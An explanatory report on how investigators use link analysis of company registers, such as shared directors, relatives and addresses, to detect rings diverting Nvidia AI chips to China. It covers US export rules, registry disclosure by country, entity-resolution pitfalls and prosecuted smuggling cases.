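# Covert Network Analysis and the Search for AI Chip Diversion Rings

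## How AI chips are diverted and what link analysis tries to find

Covert network analysis is the study of groups whose members hide their ties or activities, such as drug traffickers and terrorist cells. Its main tool is link analysis, in which investigators connect the people, companies and addresses found in records into a network and draw inferences from the ties. The United States restricts sales of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, but some still get there through diversion. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country that the export rules forbid, after a sale that looked lawful. The people and companies who cooperate in it make up a diversion ring, and in recent years investigators have also used link analysis to look for these rings.

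A ring usually needs a company that can place an order without arousing suspicion. A front company poses as the real buyer or user of goods meant for someone else. It may also be a shell company, which has little or no business of its own, although many shell companies are lawful. Company registers hold names and addresses, so a ring that sets up companies tends to leave some trace of who set them up. Analysts look for directors, relatives and offices that appear more than once. Judging how reliably such overlaps expose a ring is harder than it looks from a finished network diagram.

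AI chip diversion is no longer seriously disputed. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). By then, the research group Epoch AI had tallied allegations covering the equivalent of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to the end of 2025.

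### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the export rules. Anyone who wants to export an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence from BIS. How it treats the application depends on the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the agency's index of computing speed, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials weigh applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. For chips above those limits, officials start from a presumption of denial.

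The concession for the H200 covers only exports from the United States. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter may send China no more than half as many units as it has shipped to US customers. If an H200 is already in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies to anyone who wants to send it on to China. The presumption also applies to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. An H200 can therefore reach the same Chinese city lawfully or by diversion, depending on its route.

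The lawful route for AI chips into China has nearly closed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, while Chinese companies' need for computing power kept growing.

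In the latest change, on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to shipments bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency judges to carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Before that date, a seller could ship to a genuinely Malaysian-owned customer in Malaysia without a licence. A ring that relied on a front company there now has to make false statements to get a licence, pass the front off as American-owned, or set up in a country that is not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, so the last option may not stay open for long.

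BIS also closed a gap that let Chinese companies rent time on chips in foreign data centres without taking delivery of them. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across linked sites, or about 570 chips at January's 21,000 ceiling. Renting is not diversion in the sense used here, since the chip stays where its seller sent it. But the rule also requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to examine their customers for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries.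 This matters a good deal for link analysis because sellers must now look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whoever is named on paper.

BIS works with other agencies. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Justice Department brings criminal cases, seeking extradition if necessary, and BIS can impose civil penalties on its own authority, including on foreigners. BIS has modest resources for policing a worldwide market. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judged that the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for 2027 would not fully close the gap in its resources, and they favour checks that private companies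 can carry out.

### The route of one server

Suppose a company in Singapore orders a server with H200 chips. Nvidia designs the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and Nvidia sells them to a server builder such as Dell, Super Micro or Lenovo, which installs them in a machine. Some customers buy directly from the builder or from Nvidia. In longer chains, the builder sells to one of a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro, the distributor sells to a reseller, and the reseller sells to the company that has declared itself the end user. Avellar and Grunewald note that distributors rarely deal with end users and that the resellers are numerous, small and scattered around the world.

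Each seller knows the company that pays it, but what it knows about companies further along the chain is mostly what that buyer chooses to pass on, typically a signed statement naming the end user and the purpose. Nvidia can know Dell very well and the Singapore company hardly at all. Only the reseller deals directly with the customer, and the reseller may be part of the diversion ring.

Diversion can occur at several points along this route. An insider at the server builder can help arrange a sale while knowing its real destination, as prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro. The reseller can name a real or invented end user and sell to somebody else. A front company can take delivery, store the servers for a week and forward them. A genuine data centre can buy more servers than it needs and sell the surplus. The goods can also be rerouted in transit,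 where Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* places much of the risk. It divides the smuggling route into procurement, customs, the port of exit and transshipment through third countries, and only procurement concerns who buys. Company records can help with that stage but contain little about the other three, except where a ring also owns the freight company.

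BIS can see more of the trade than any seller because exporters must electronically file the details of each shipment before it leaves the United States. The agency does not publish these filings, so journalists and academics who study diversion work without them. The filings show what left the country and for whom, but not later resales between foreign companies. Most buyers do not have to keep an inventory that an inspector could compare with the filings.

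The law puts some pressure on sellers to look beyond the next buyer, though how much is debatable. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes a duty on exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, with gaps in enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald stress that once a distributor or reseller has sold a chip on, Nvidia and the server builder are liable only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. The idea of a red flag connects the two accounts. A red flag, such as an order out of proportion to the buyer's stated business, does not prove a violation, but it obliges the seller to ask further questions before shipping. A seller also breaks the rules by deliberately avoiding red flags, for example by telling sales staff to steer customers away from the subject of end use.

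### Nodes, ties and brokers

In a network, a node is a person, company or address, and a tie is a recorded relation between two nodes. An invented example has six nodes. A is an office address in Singapore where three companies, B, C and D, are registered. B owns C, and C owns part of D. E is a businessman who lists A as his own address and is a director of B. He is also a director of F, a trading company in Shenzhen. The first five nodes form a tight cluster, and F's only recorded tie to it is through E.

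Analysts often start by looking for the most important node, and two common measures rank nodes differently. Degree centrality is the number of ties a node has. Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. If two paths are equally short, each counts as half.

| Node | What it is | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Office address | 4 | 3.5 |
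| B | Company, owner of C | 3 | 1 |
| C | Company, part-owner of D | 3 | 0.5 |
| D | Company | 2 | 0 |
| E | Director of B and F | 3 | 4 |
| F | Trading company in Shenzhen | 1 | 0 |

E has a betweenness score of 4 because every path from F to A, B, C or D passes through him. A lies on the only shortest path between D and E and between D and F, which gives it 2, plus partial credit for three other pairs. An analyst who ranked the nodes by degree would start with the address, which may belong to an agent who rents it to hundreds of unrelated firms. If she ranked them by betweenness, she would start with E, the broker, who alone connects the Singapore companies to a possible buyer in China.

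E's narrow lead in betweenness depends on one line. If the record of his directorship in Shenzhen is missing, his betweenness falls from 4 to 0 and the address ranks first by both measures. The line also assumes that the directors of B and F are the same man, not two men with the same name. Deciding whether two records refer to the same person or company is called entity resolution, and every network built from registers depends on it. Even a complete and correct drawing does not show where any chips went, and an honest exporter with a sister firm in Shenzhen would produce the same six nodes.

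### Three tasks

An investigator can ask three quite different things of a network like this one.

An analyst looking for an unknown ring has no suspect to start from, only a company register or a seller's customer list. The analyst hopes that rings differ visibly from ordinary business groups, for example by having several young companies that share one address and one director. Rings are hard to distinguish this way because lawful companies often share addresses and directors too.

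Extending a known ring starts from a seed, which is a person or company already under suspicion. If customs officers have caught company B, the analyst looks for others tied to it and finds E and F within two steps. Much commercial screening works this way. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter customer checks, in which exporters would use specialised software to search corporate filings for links between a buyer and parties of concern. These include companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and each listed company serves as a seed. They rate such checks as moderately effective for screening buyers before export, but of no use for monitoring afterwards. The checks would also miss a ring whose members have no tie to any listed party.

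Proving diversion requires showing that a particular chip went where the rules forbid and, to hold a seller liable for a reseller's conduct, that the seller knew. Serial numbers, shipping records, inspections and messages can provide that evidence, but a shared director is not enough to prove either point. Ownership links can prove part of a case because the licence requirement can depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A documented chain of shareholdings from Singapore to Shenzhen, for example, can establish that a sale needed a licence. Other links, such as a common address or a cousin on the board, do not establish this.

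Congress is considering a more direct way to prove diversion. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that senators were weighing for the annual defence bill in mid-November, would require ways to verify where exported chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). One option is for chips to answer signals from servers at known locations, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. This would reveal a diverted chip only after someone had installed and connected it. It would not identify who had moved the chip, so investigators would still need to trace links from it to the people involved.

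Three measures help evaluate any such search. Precision is the share of flagged companies that are diverting chips. Recall is the share of companies diverting chips that are flagged. The base rate is the share of all companies examined that are diverting chips.

The reliability of link analysis has to be judged separately for each task, because the same tie is stronger evidence in some tasks than in others. In a search that doesn't start from a known diverter, the base rate of diversion is probably very low, so even a rare coincidence will turn up mostly among innocent firms. Recall is also hard to measure, since nobody has a list of the rings that went unnoticed. Among firms linked to a confirmed diverter, the base rate should be higher, and the main doubt is whether the records include the members who took most care to stay out of them. In a prosecution, such percentages can't decide the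 case, because the court is judging one defendant, and a method that is right about nine companies in ten could still be wrong about that one.

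## What company records show about directors, relatives and addresses

The six-node network above was given, but a real analyst has to build one from filings, the documents that a company submits to an official register when it starts up, changes directors or moves. She collects the filings, decides which names refer to the same person or company, and links each company to its people and addresses. Then she usually removes the people and addresses and links companies directly if they shared one. She gives each of these direct links a weight and looks at the clusters that form. If she guesses wrong at any step, the diagram will contain a false link that looks just like the others.

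### The ties in the filings

Analysts who study a whole country usually get its company register through a commercial database. Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen (2021) did this for the Netherlands in *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry*, obtaining data on 1,894,265 companies and 1,365,181 directors. The data had no field for past addresses, so the researchers extracted these from free-text notes about legal events. If a ring has moved out of a shared office, such a note may be the only record that it was there.

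| Tie | What it may show | Innocent explanations | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared director | One person helps to run both companies | A business group; a professional board member | Most company registers |
| Nominee director | Somebody prefers to keep their own name off the record | A foreign owner needs a local director; privacy | Registers list the director but seldom mark the person as a nominee |
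| Shareholder | One party owns part of both, and may control them | Ordinary investment; a holding company | Some registers, including those of the UK, Singapore and Hong Kong |
| Relative | Trust between the people, or a stand-in for the real organiser | A family business | Press, court files, social media; almost never a register |
| Registered address | Shared premises | A formation agent, an accountant, a serviced office | Nearly every register |
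| Phone or email | One person handles the paperwork of both | An agent who files for many clients | Some registers, company websites, trade directories |

A nominee director lends their name to a company that someone else runs. In the Netherlands, anyone who does this for clients needs a licence, so Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues could study a list of lawful nominees. The average licensed director managed 19.7 companies. About half of the directors who managed more than 30 had a licence or worked for a firm that had one, and the others included people in fund management, property and food processing. Serving on a very large number of boards therefore tends to reflect a person's profession.

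Directors with only one or two posts are harder to interpret. The Dutch team dropped them all because it could not tell from public records whether someone was a nominee with a single client or a freelancer. That left 36,543 directors, or 2.7 per cent of the total. If a ring had paid a different stranger to front each of its companies, this filter would have excluded those directors.

Shareholdings matter most legally, because licence requirements can depend on them. C4ADS (2026) traced them in its study of Megaspeed, a large importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. A shared phone number or email address doesn't have the same legal significance, but it can be good evidence of who does the work. If two trading companies list the same mobile number, the same person probably does the work for both, unless the number belongs to a shared accountant.

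### Relatives

A cautious organiser can put a spouse's or cousin's name on the paperwork, so investigators want to know who is related to whom. Company registers do not record this. In the UK, the register must list people with significant control. *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a guide from the UK registrar, Companies House, gives as one example a relative who no longer runs the company but still approves its major decisions. The register would name that person but not record the family relationship.

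Investigators infer family ties, usually starting with surnames. In *Who Sits Where?*, Sancheti, Karlapalem and Vemuri (2026) collected the boards of Indian companies and found that 30 per cent had at least two directors with the same surname. They warn that a shared surname does not establish kinship. In India it can reflect community or caste, and in some families the father's first name becomes the child's last name.

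They also ran web searches on a pair of directors and gave the text to a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which had to choose from a fixed list of relationships or answer that the text contained none. It correctly identified an uncle and nephew with different surnames, a tie that surname matching would have missed. But both men came from one of India's largest conglomerates, which gets a lot of press coverage. The same search on the two directors of a year-old trading company in Johor would probably return nothing, and that wouldn't mean they are unrelated.

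Shared Chinese surnames are even weaker evidence of family ties. According to Shine's *Most common Chinese surnames in 2020 same as 2019*, five surnames (Wang, Li, Zhang, Liu and Chen) cover 30.8 per cent of the registered population. If five unrelated people chosen at random from that population formed a board, at least two would share one of these surnames about 16 per cent of the time, and counting other surnames would raise the figure.

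Surname matching also misses many real relatives. *Understanding Naming Conventions in China to Enhance Investigations*, from the corporate data vendor Sayari, notes that Chinese spouses almost never take each other's surname, so a couple who each front a company will rarely match. Siblings or cousins of the same generation sometimes share a character in their given names, though less often than they used to. A shared character is a better clue than a shared surname, but strangers can match too because parents choose from a fairly small stock of popular characters. In practice, a claim of kinship needs a document that mentions the relationship, such as a court file, a household record or an interview.

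### What the registers disclose at the end of 2026

Sellers in many countries now have to look for the beneficial owner behind a buyer. The information they can find in a public register depends heavily on where the buyer is incorporated.

In the United States, companies register with the states, most of which do not ask who owns them. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, but the database was never open to the public. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting American companies, and U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the exemption was permanent. FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported. The final rule took effect on 14 August, according to *FinCEN Permanently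 Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues.

Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report their owners to FinCEN, and they report only foreign owners. A company formed in Delaware by a Chinese investor does not have to report its owners. The November 2026 chip rule exempts American-owned buyers, but if a ring presents its front company as American-owned, there is no federal ownership register to check the claim against.

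The UK's company register, Companies House, publishes each company's directors and its people with significant control, who include anyone with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes. Four partners with exactly a quarter each would not qualify through their shares. Since 18 November 2025, both groups have also had to prove their identity. By 11 November 2026, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirement and another 11.4 per cent were on the way to compliance or enforcement, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026). A week later, the registrar put the share at about 90 per cent of live companies in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026).

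Companies House has also removed 151,000 company addresses from the register since March 2024, according to Cogency Global's *Director ID Verification in the UK* (2026). The removals and the identity checks make invented directors and borrowed addresses harder to use, but they do little to stop a real person who proves his identity and then signs whatever he is paid to sign.

In the European Union, each member state keeps its own register of beneficial owners. For a few years anyone could consult these registers, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that general public access violated the owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups, and member states had until 10 July 2026 to write that rule into national law.

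Singapore's registrar sells a profile of any company that lists its directors, shareholders and address. Companies must also file details of the people who control them, but only public agencies can read those. Every company needs at least one director who lives in Singapore, so foreign owners often hire a nominee. Since June 2025 the profile has shown that a director is a nominee, though not for whom. An analyst can therefore give less weight to links through that director without having to guess who is a nominee. In Malaysia, a paid company search also shows directors and shareholders. Under a 2024 amendment, companies there must report their beneficial owners, whose details are visible to the authorities but not to the general public.

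In Hong Kong, each company keeps its own register of significant controllers and shows it to law enforcement officers on demand. The public can still look up directors, but since October 2022 the Companies Registry has shown a correspondence address instead of a director's home address, and only part of the identity number. The home address and full identity number were the best details for telling apart two people with the same name.

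Mainland China publishes free records on its companies, including their shareholders and legal representative, the one person who can sign for the company. The records are in Chinese characters and omit identity numbers. Since November 2024, companies have also had to report their beneficial owners to a central bank database that the public can't search. Foreign researchers have found access to Chinese corporate data patchier since about 2023.

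Along a typical diversion route, a seller can usually learn who sits on a company's board in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Hong Kong, and often who holds its shares, but not who controls a shareholder that is itself a company registered elsewhere. The seller can ask the customer for that information. Under the stricter checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose, exporters would collect the customer's registration number, its ownership with percentages, and the names of its directors and significant shareholders. They add that a screening platform with incomplete or outdated data may miss a sophisticated buyer, and that customers can falsify the records they submit. A front company is unlikely to answer truthfully, but a false answer can later help to prove that the customer lied.

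### One name, many people

Once the analyst has the filings, she must decide which names refer to the same person. Some registers make this easy. India, for example, gives each director an identification number for life. The Austrian register identifies people only by name and address, so Göschlberger and Deliu (2022), in *BiRank vs PageRank*, had to match its entries to tax files by comparing the text. Most registers in countries along the chip routes don't give the public a complete identity number either.

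Matching directors by name is very unreliable with common Chinese names. CGTN's *Wang remains the most common surname in China* (2020) reported that 252,224 men and 42,058 women had the name Zhang Wei. Shine's *China announces most popular names of 2019* reported 287,101 people called Wang Wei and over 270,000 called Li Na. A director called Zhang Wei in Shenzhen and another in Singapore are probably different people unless something besides the name connects them.

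Transliteration makes it even harder to tell people apart by name. Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, drops the tones and merges characters that sound alike, so "Wang Wei" can stand for at least three different names. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 81,177 distinct author names in characters on 65,241 Chinese physics papers, but 68,601 in Pinyin, about 15 per cent fewer. The team's method attributed the 81,177 names to 106,411 people, so even the characters did not distinguish everyone.

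Their method treats two authors with the same name as one person if they share a co-author, work at similar-sounding institutions, write on very similar subjects, or cite each other. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.88 out of 1 for names in Pinyin and 0.89 for names in Chinese characters, tested on 80 pairs that native speakers checked by hand. The obvious equivalent for companies would be to treat two directors called Wang Wei as one person if they share an address or a fellow director.

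That rule is reasonable but partly circular, because the analyst uses ties to decide who is who and then uses those identities to draw more ties. Suppose two men called Wang Wei each run a company registered at the same formation agent's office, along with hundreds of others. The rule merges the two men because their companies share an address, and the network then wrongly shows one director connecting two unrelated businesses.

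A merged record like this can easily look like the most important person in the network. In Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* (2000), the most prolific author in a biomedical database was a T. Suzuki with 1,697 papers in five years, close to one a day. Newman concluded that the database had combined several people with the same name. A merged Wang Wei with seats on forty boards would likewise rank high on degree and betweenness, so an analyst looking for brokers would investigate him first.

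Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and count one person as several. Sayari notes that a person may put the surname last in Latin letters, hyphenate the given name or not, or use one of the older spelling systems common outside the mainland. A man listed as Lui on a Hong Kong filing will have a different surname in Pinyin on his mainland one. The two entries will not match unless the analyst has the Chinese characters, which many international databases leave out.

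Software can do much of the work of matching records, but it also produces false matches. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested matching programs on 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Staff at OpenSanctions, which compiles such lists, had judged most of the pairs by hand. The organisation's own rule-based matcher found 99.4 per cent of the true matches, and 84.5 per cent of the pairs it labelled as matches were correct.

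The second figure makes the matcher look better than it is, because 77 per cent of the test pairs were true matches. It wrongly joined about 62 per cent of the pairs that were different people or companies. OpenSanctions sets the matcher to catch everything and relies on its staff to remove the errors, which works only if someone checks the matches. The matcher gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who had the same name but different identity numbers and different fathers' names.

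GPT-4o, the best of the language models that Smith and colleagues tried, wrongly joined only about 4 per cent of the non-matching pairs. It may do worse on chip buyers. Only 0.40 per cent of the entities in the test had names in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script, and the models' mistakes were concentrated in pairs written in different scripts and pairs with small data-entry errors. The standard prompt also told the models to treat two records as the same entity unless something in them conflicted. That works when records include birth dates and identity numbers, but records that give little more than a name seldom contain anything that could conflict.

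An analyst can limit the effect of mistaken matches by asking for the name in its original characters and marking doubtful matches with dotted lines, so readers can see which ties in the diagram depend on them. This takes longer than accepting the software's matches and makes the diagram look less impressive.

### From shared addresses to linked companies

The network now has two kinds of node, companies and the people or addresses linked to them. To compare companies, analysts usually convert it into a network of companies alone, in which two companies have a tie if they share at least one person or address. This step, called projection, always loses information, as *How to project a bipartite network?* (2007) points out. For example, three companies form the same triangle whether all three share one director or each pair shares a different one.

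Projection also multiplies ties. A director of *n* companies has *n* ties in the original network, which become *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties between companies in the projected one. When Göschlberger and Deliu projected thirty years of managing director records from the Austrian register, 959,693 ties became 4,506,002. The twenty people with the most companies accounted for 602,421 of the projected ties, or 13 per cent.

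Shared addresses can create far more misleading ties than shared people. A formation agent, a firm that sets up companies for clients, might register 500 of them at its own office, which would create 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 ties between pairs of companies. If every tie counts the same, the agent's clients will form the largest and densest cluster in the network, and an actual ring of six companies elsewhere will be easy to miss.

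The usual remedy is to give a tie less weight the more companies share the address or other link behind it. Newman proposed such a rule for scientists who write papers together. If *k* companies share an address, each pair gets a weight of 1/(*k* − 1). For the agent's office, with 500 companies, this is 1/499, or about 0.002. Each company's ties through the office then add up to 1, however many companies share it.

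In an invented example, companies P and Q both use the agent's office and share a nominee director who sits on 200 boards. Companies R and S share an address, a room above a shop, with only one other company, and they have the same director, who sits on no other board.

| Pair | Shared address | Shared director | Number of ties | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 500 companies (1/499) | 200 companies (1/199) | 2 | 0.007 |
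| R and S | 3 companies (1/2) | 2 companies (1/1) | 2 | 1.5 |

An analyst who only counted ties would rate the two pairs equal. With the weights, the link between R and S is more than 200 times as strong as the first pair's. That makes sense, because the first pair's ties may mean only that both bought the same package from the same agent.

The exact formula is a matter of choice. *The strength of strong ties in scientific collaboration networks* (2011) justifies 1/(*k* − 1) on the grounds that authors divide their time among their co-authors, and notes that other definitions are possible. This reasoning suits a director quite well but makes little sense for a building. One alternative, common in text search, is the logarithm of how rare the shared item is. In a register of two million companies, using base 2, this gives the agent's office a weight of about 12 and the room above the shop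 about 19. The office is then a slightly weaker tie than the room, whereas the first formula made it about 250 times weaker. The facts about the companies are the same under both formulas, so an analyst who presents a ranking ought to say which formula produced it and whether another would reverse it.

Adding up the weights also treats each tie as separate evidence. If the director of R and S owns the room above the shop, the companies share an address because they share a director, and the sum counts one fact twice.

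Giving less weight to addresses shared by many companies also has a drawback. A ring can buy the agent's package like anybody else, and its shared address then carries almost no weight. It is therefore better to keep common addresses in the data than to delete them, as some researchers do with papers that have too many authors. A common address can still narrow a search, for instance to whichever of the agent's 500 clients also list the same mobile number.

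An analyst can also skip the projection and work directly with a network of both companies and people. Göschlberger and Deliu tried both methods on the same Austrian data, and the calculation took 112 minutes on the unprojected network and 259 minutes on the projected one. They also weighted each directorship by the number of years it had lasted. That seems sensible for tax fraud, but it may be the wrong way round for chip diversion, since a front company that exists for one order has no long-serving directors.

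### Reading the clusters

Analysts are most likely to misread a cluster when they follow ties too far. The Austrian network had 39,787 separate pieces. The largest contained 190,273 companies, about 44 per cent of the total, and the second largest contained 61. An investigator who started from one suspect and kept following shared directors would very likely either run out of companies quickly or end up with almost half the register. A company's connection to a known diverter therefore means very little without the number of steps between them and the kind of tie.

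Searching outwards from a seed company also makes the people around it look suspiciously well connected. Sancheti and colleagues started with one Indian conglomerate and followed directorships until they had 54,216 directors and 87,187 companies. About 42 per cent of these directors held three or more posts, compared with 2.7 per cent in the whole Dutch register. The two countries differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the method, because following ties reaches people with many ties first. It is fairer to compare a seed company's network with one collected in the same way around a lawful company of similar size and age.

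Another way to find tight groups is to look for people who repeatedly appear together. Sancheti and colleagues found 5,972 sets of directors who sat together on at least nine boards. The top pair served together at 69 companies. Four of the top five sets involved family-owned companies, and four involved property or infrastructure, where developers often form many companies.

The densest clusters in a company register are likely to be family firms doing ordinary business, so an analyst needs other evidence to pick out a ring. The most useful information in the same filings is often the dates. A company formed six weeks before it ordered servers, or one that changed its directors and declared line of business just before the order, is more suspicious than one with a busy address. The records may also omit the ring's most careful member, a problem researchers have studied by deleting nodes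 from known networks. A cluster does not settle what the law may infer from a shared address, but it gives an investigator a short list of companies whose orders, shipments and messages are worth requesting.

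## How the prosecuted chip rings were found

By early December 2026, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan had brought at least eight criminal cases over the diversion of Nvidia chips. Because investigators have named the people they believe belonged to each ring, an analyst can go back to company records and check whether shared directors, relatives or addresses would have pointed to the ring before anything else did. The test is rough because prosecutors seldom explain how officials first heard of a ring.

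### Guilty pleas and open charges

The firmest facts come from guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in funding came from China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number of chips that reached China at about 1,776, based on the plea deal. Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026.

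Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. People working for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on chips in US warehouses with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. Benlin Yuan, the head of an IT services company in Virginia, allegedly helped recruit inspectors for the relabelled goods and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

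The other important plea concerns the server builder Super Micro. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom US authorities call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The four counts include conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to and will be sentenced on 8 September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

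His plea establishes only his own guilt. Wally Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Steven Chang, the former general manager of the company's Taiwan office, lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

The other cases began with charges that the defendants may still contest. Some have probably advanced since then, because on 1 December 2026 EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five of the US cases and reported judgments as well as guilty pleas. It also reported a ruling that excluded key evidence in one case, which it did not name.

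### What gave the rings away

Sellers' doubts stopped one alleged ring before it received any chips. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, acting for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and certified that they were not bound for China, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. By January 2024 English had paid more than $20 million. That month he asked the seller to add two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to an email thread about the compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread.

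The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale collapsed. In April 2024, English placed a second order, for 500 servers, in the name of another Thai company, and that sale collapsed too. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, an Nvidia spokesperson cited the complaint as evidence that the company's checks work well. English himself supplied the best clue, but the failed verification might have been enough without it.

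Prosecutors did not charge the three men until March 2026, and they have not explained what prompted the criminal inquiry. By the time they filed charges, they had the men's text messages. In one exchange, Zheng told Kelly to remove every reference to China from a draft message to possible partners, then assured him that "no one can hold it as evidence".

ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, allegedly told Super Micro on a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million that the goods were for a buyer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the buyer did not exist at the listed location, according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

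Export and business records also raised suspicion. ALX had sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, but the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from the supposed recipients. Agents later searched the office and seized the phones of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, which allegedly held messages about going through Malaysia to evade US law. Both were arrested in August 2025. Prosecutors have not said whether the officer's visit, the payments or something else first raised suspicion.

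The Super Micro ring allegedly prepared for this kind of visit. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

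To satisfy inspectors, the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers. According to EconoTimes' account of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025 while one of the auditors was away, staying with a buyer. On 18 December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

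Erich Grunewald, who has also studied chip export verification, concluded in The Substrate in May 2026 that outside interventions, not Super Micro's own vetting, had been decisive. The August audit fits this conclusion, since the company's staff went to look and allegedly counted fakes. Epoch AI noted that BIS had also put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public. The reason for the hold is unclear.

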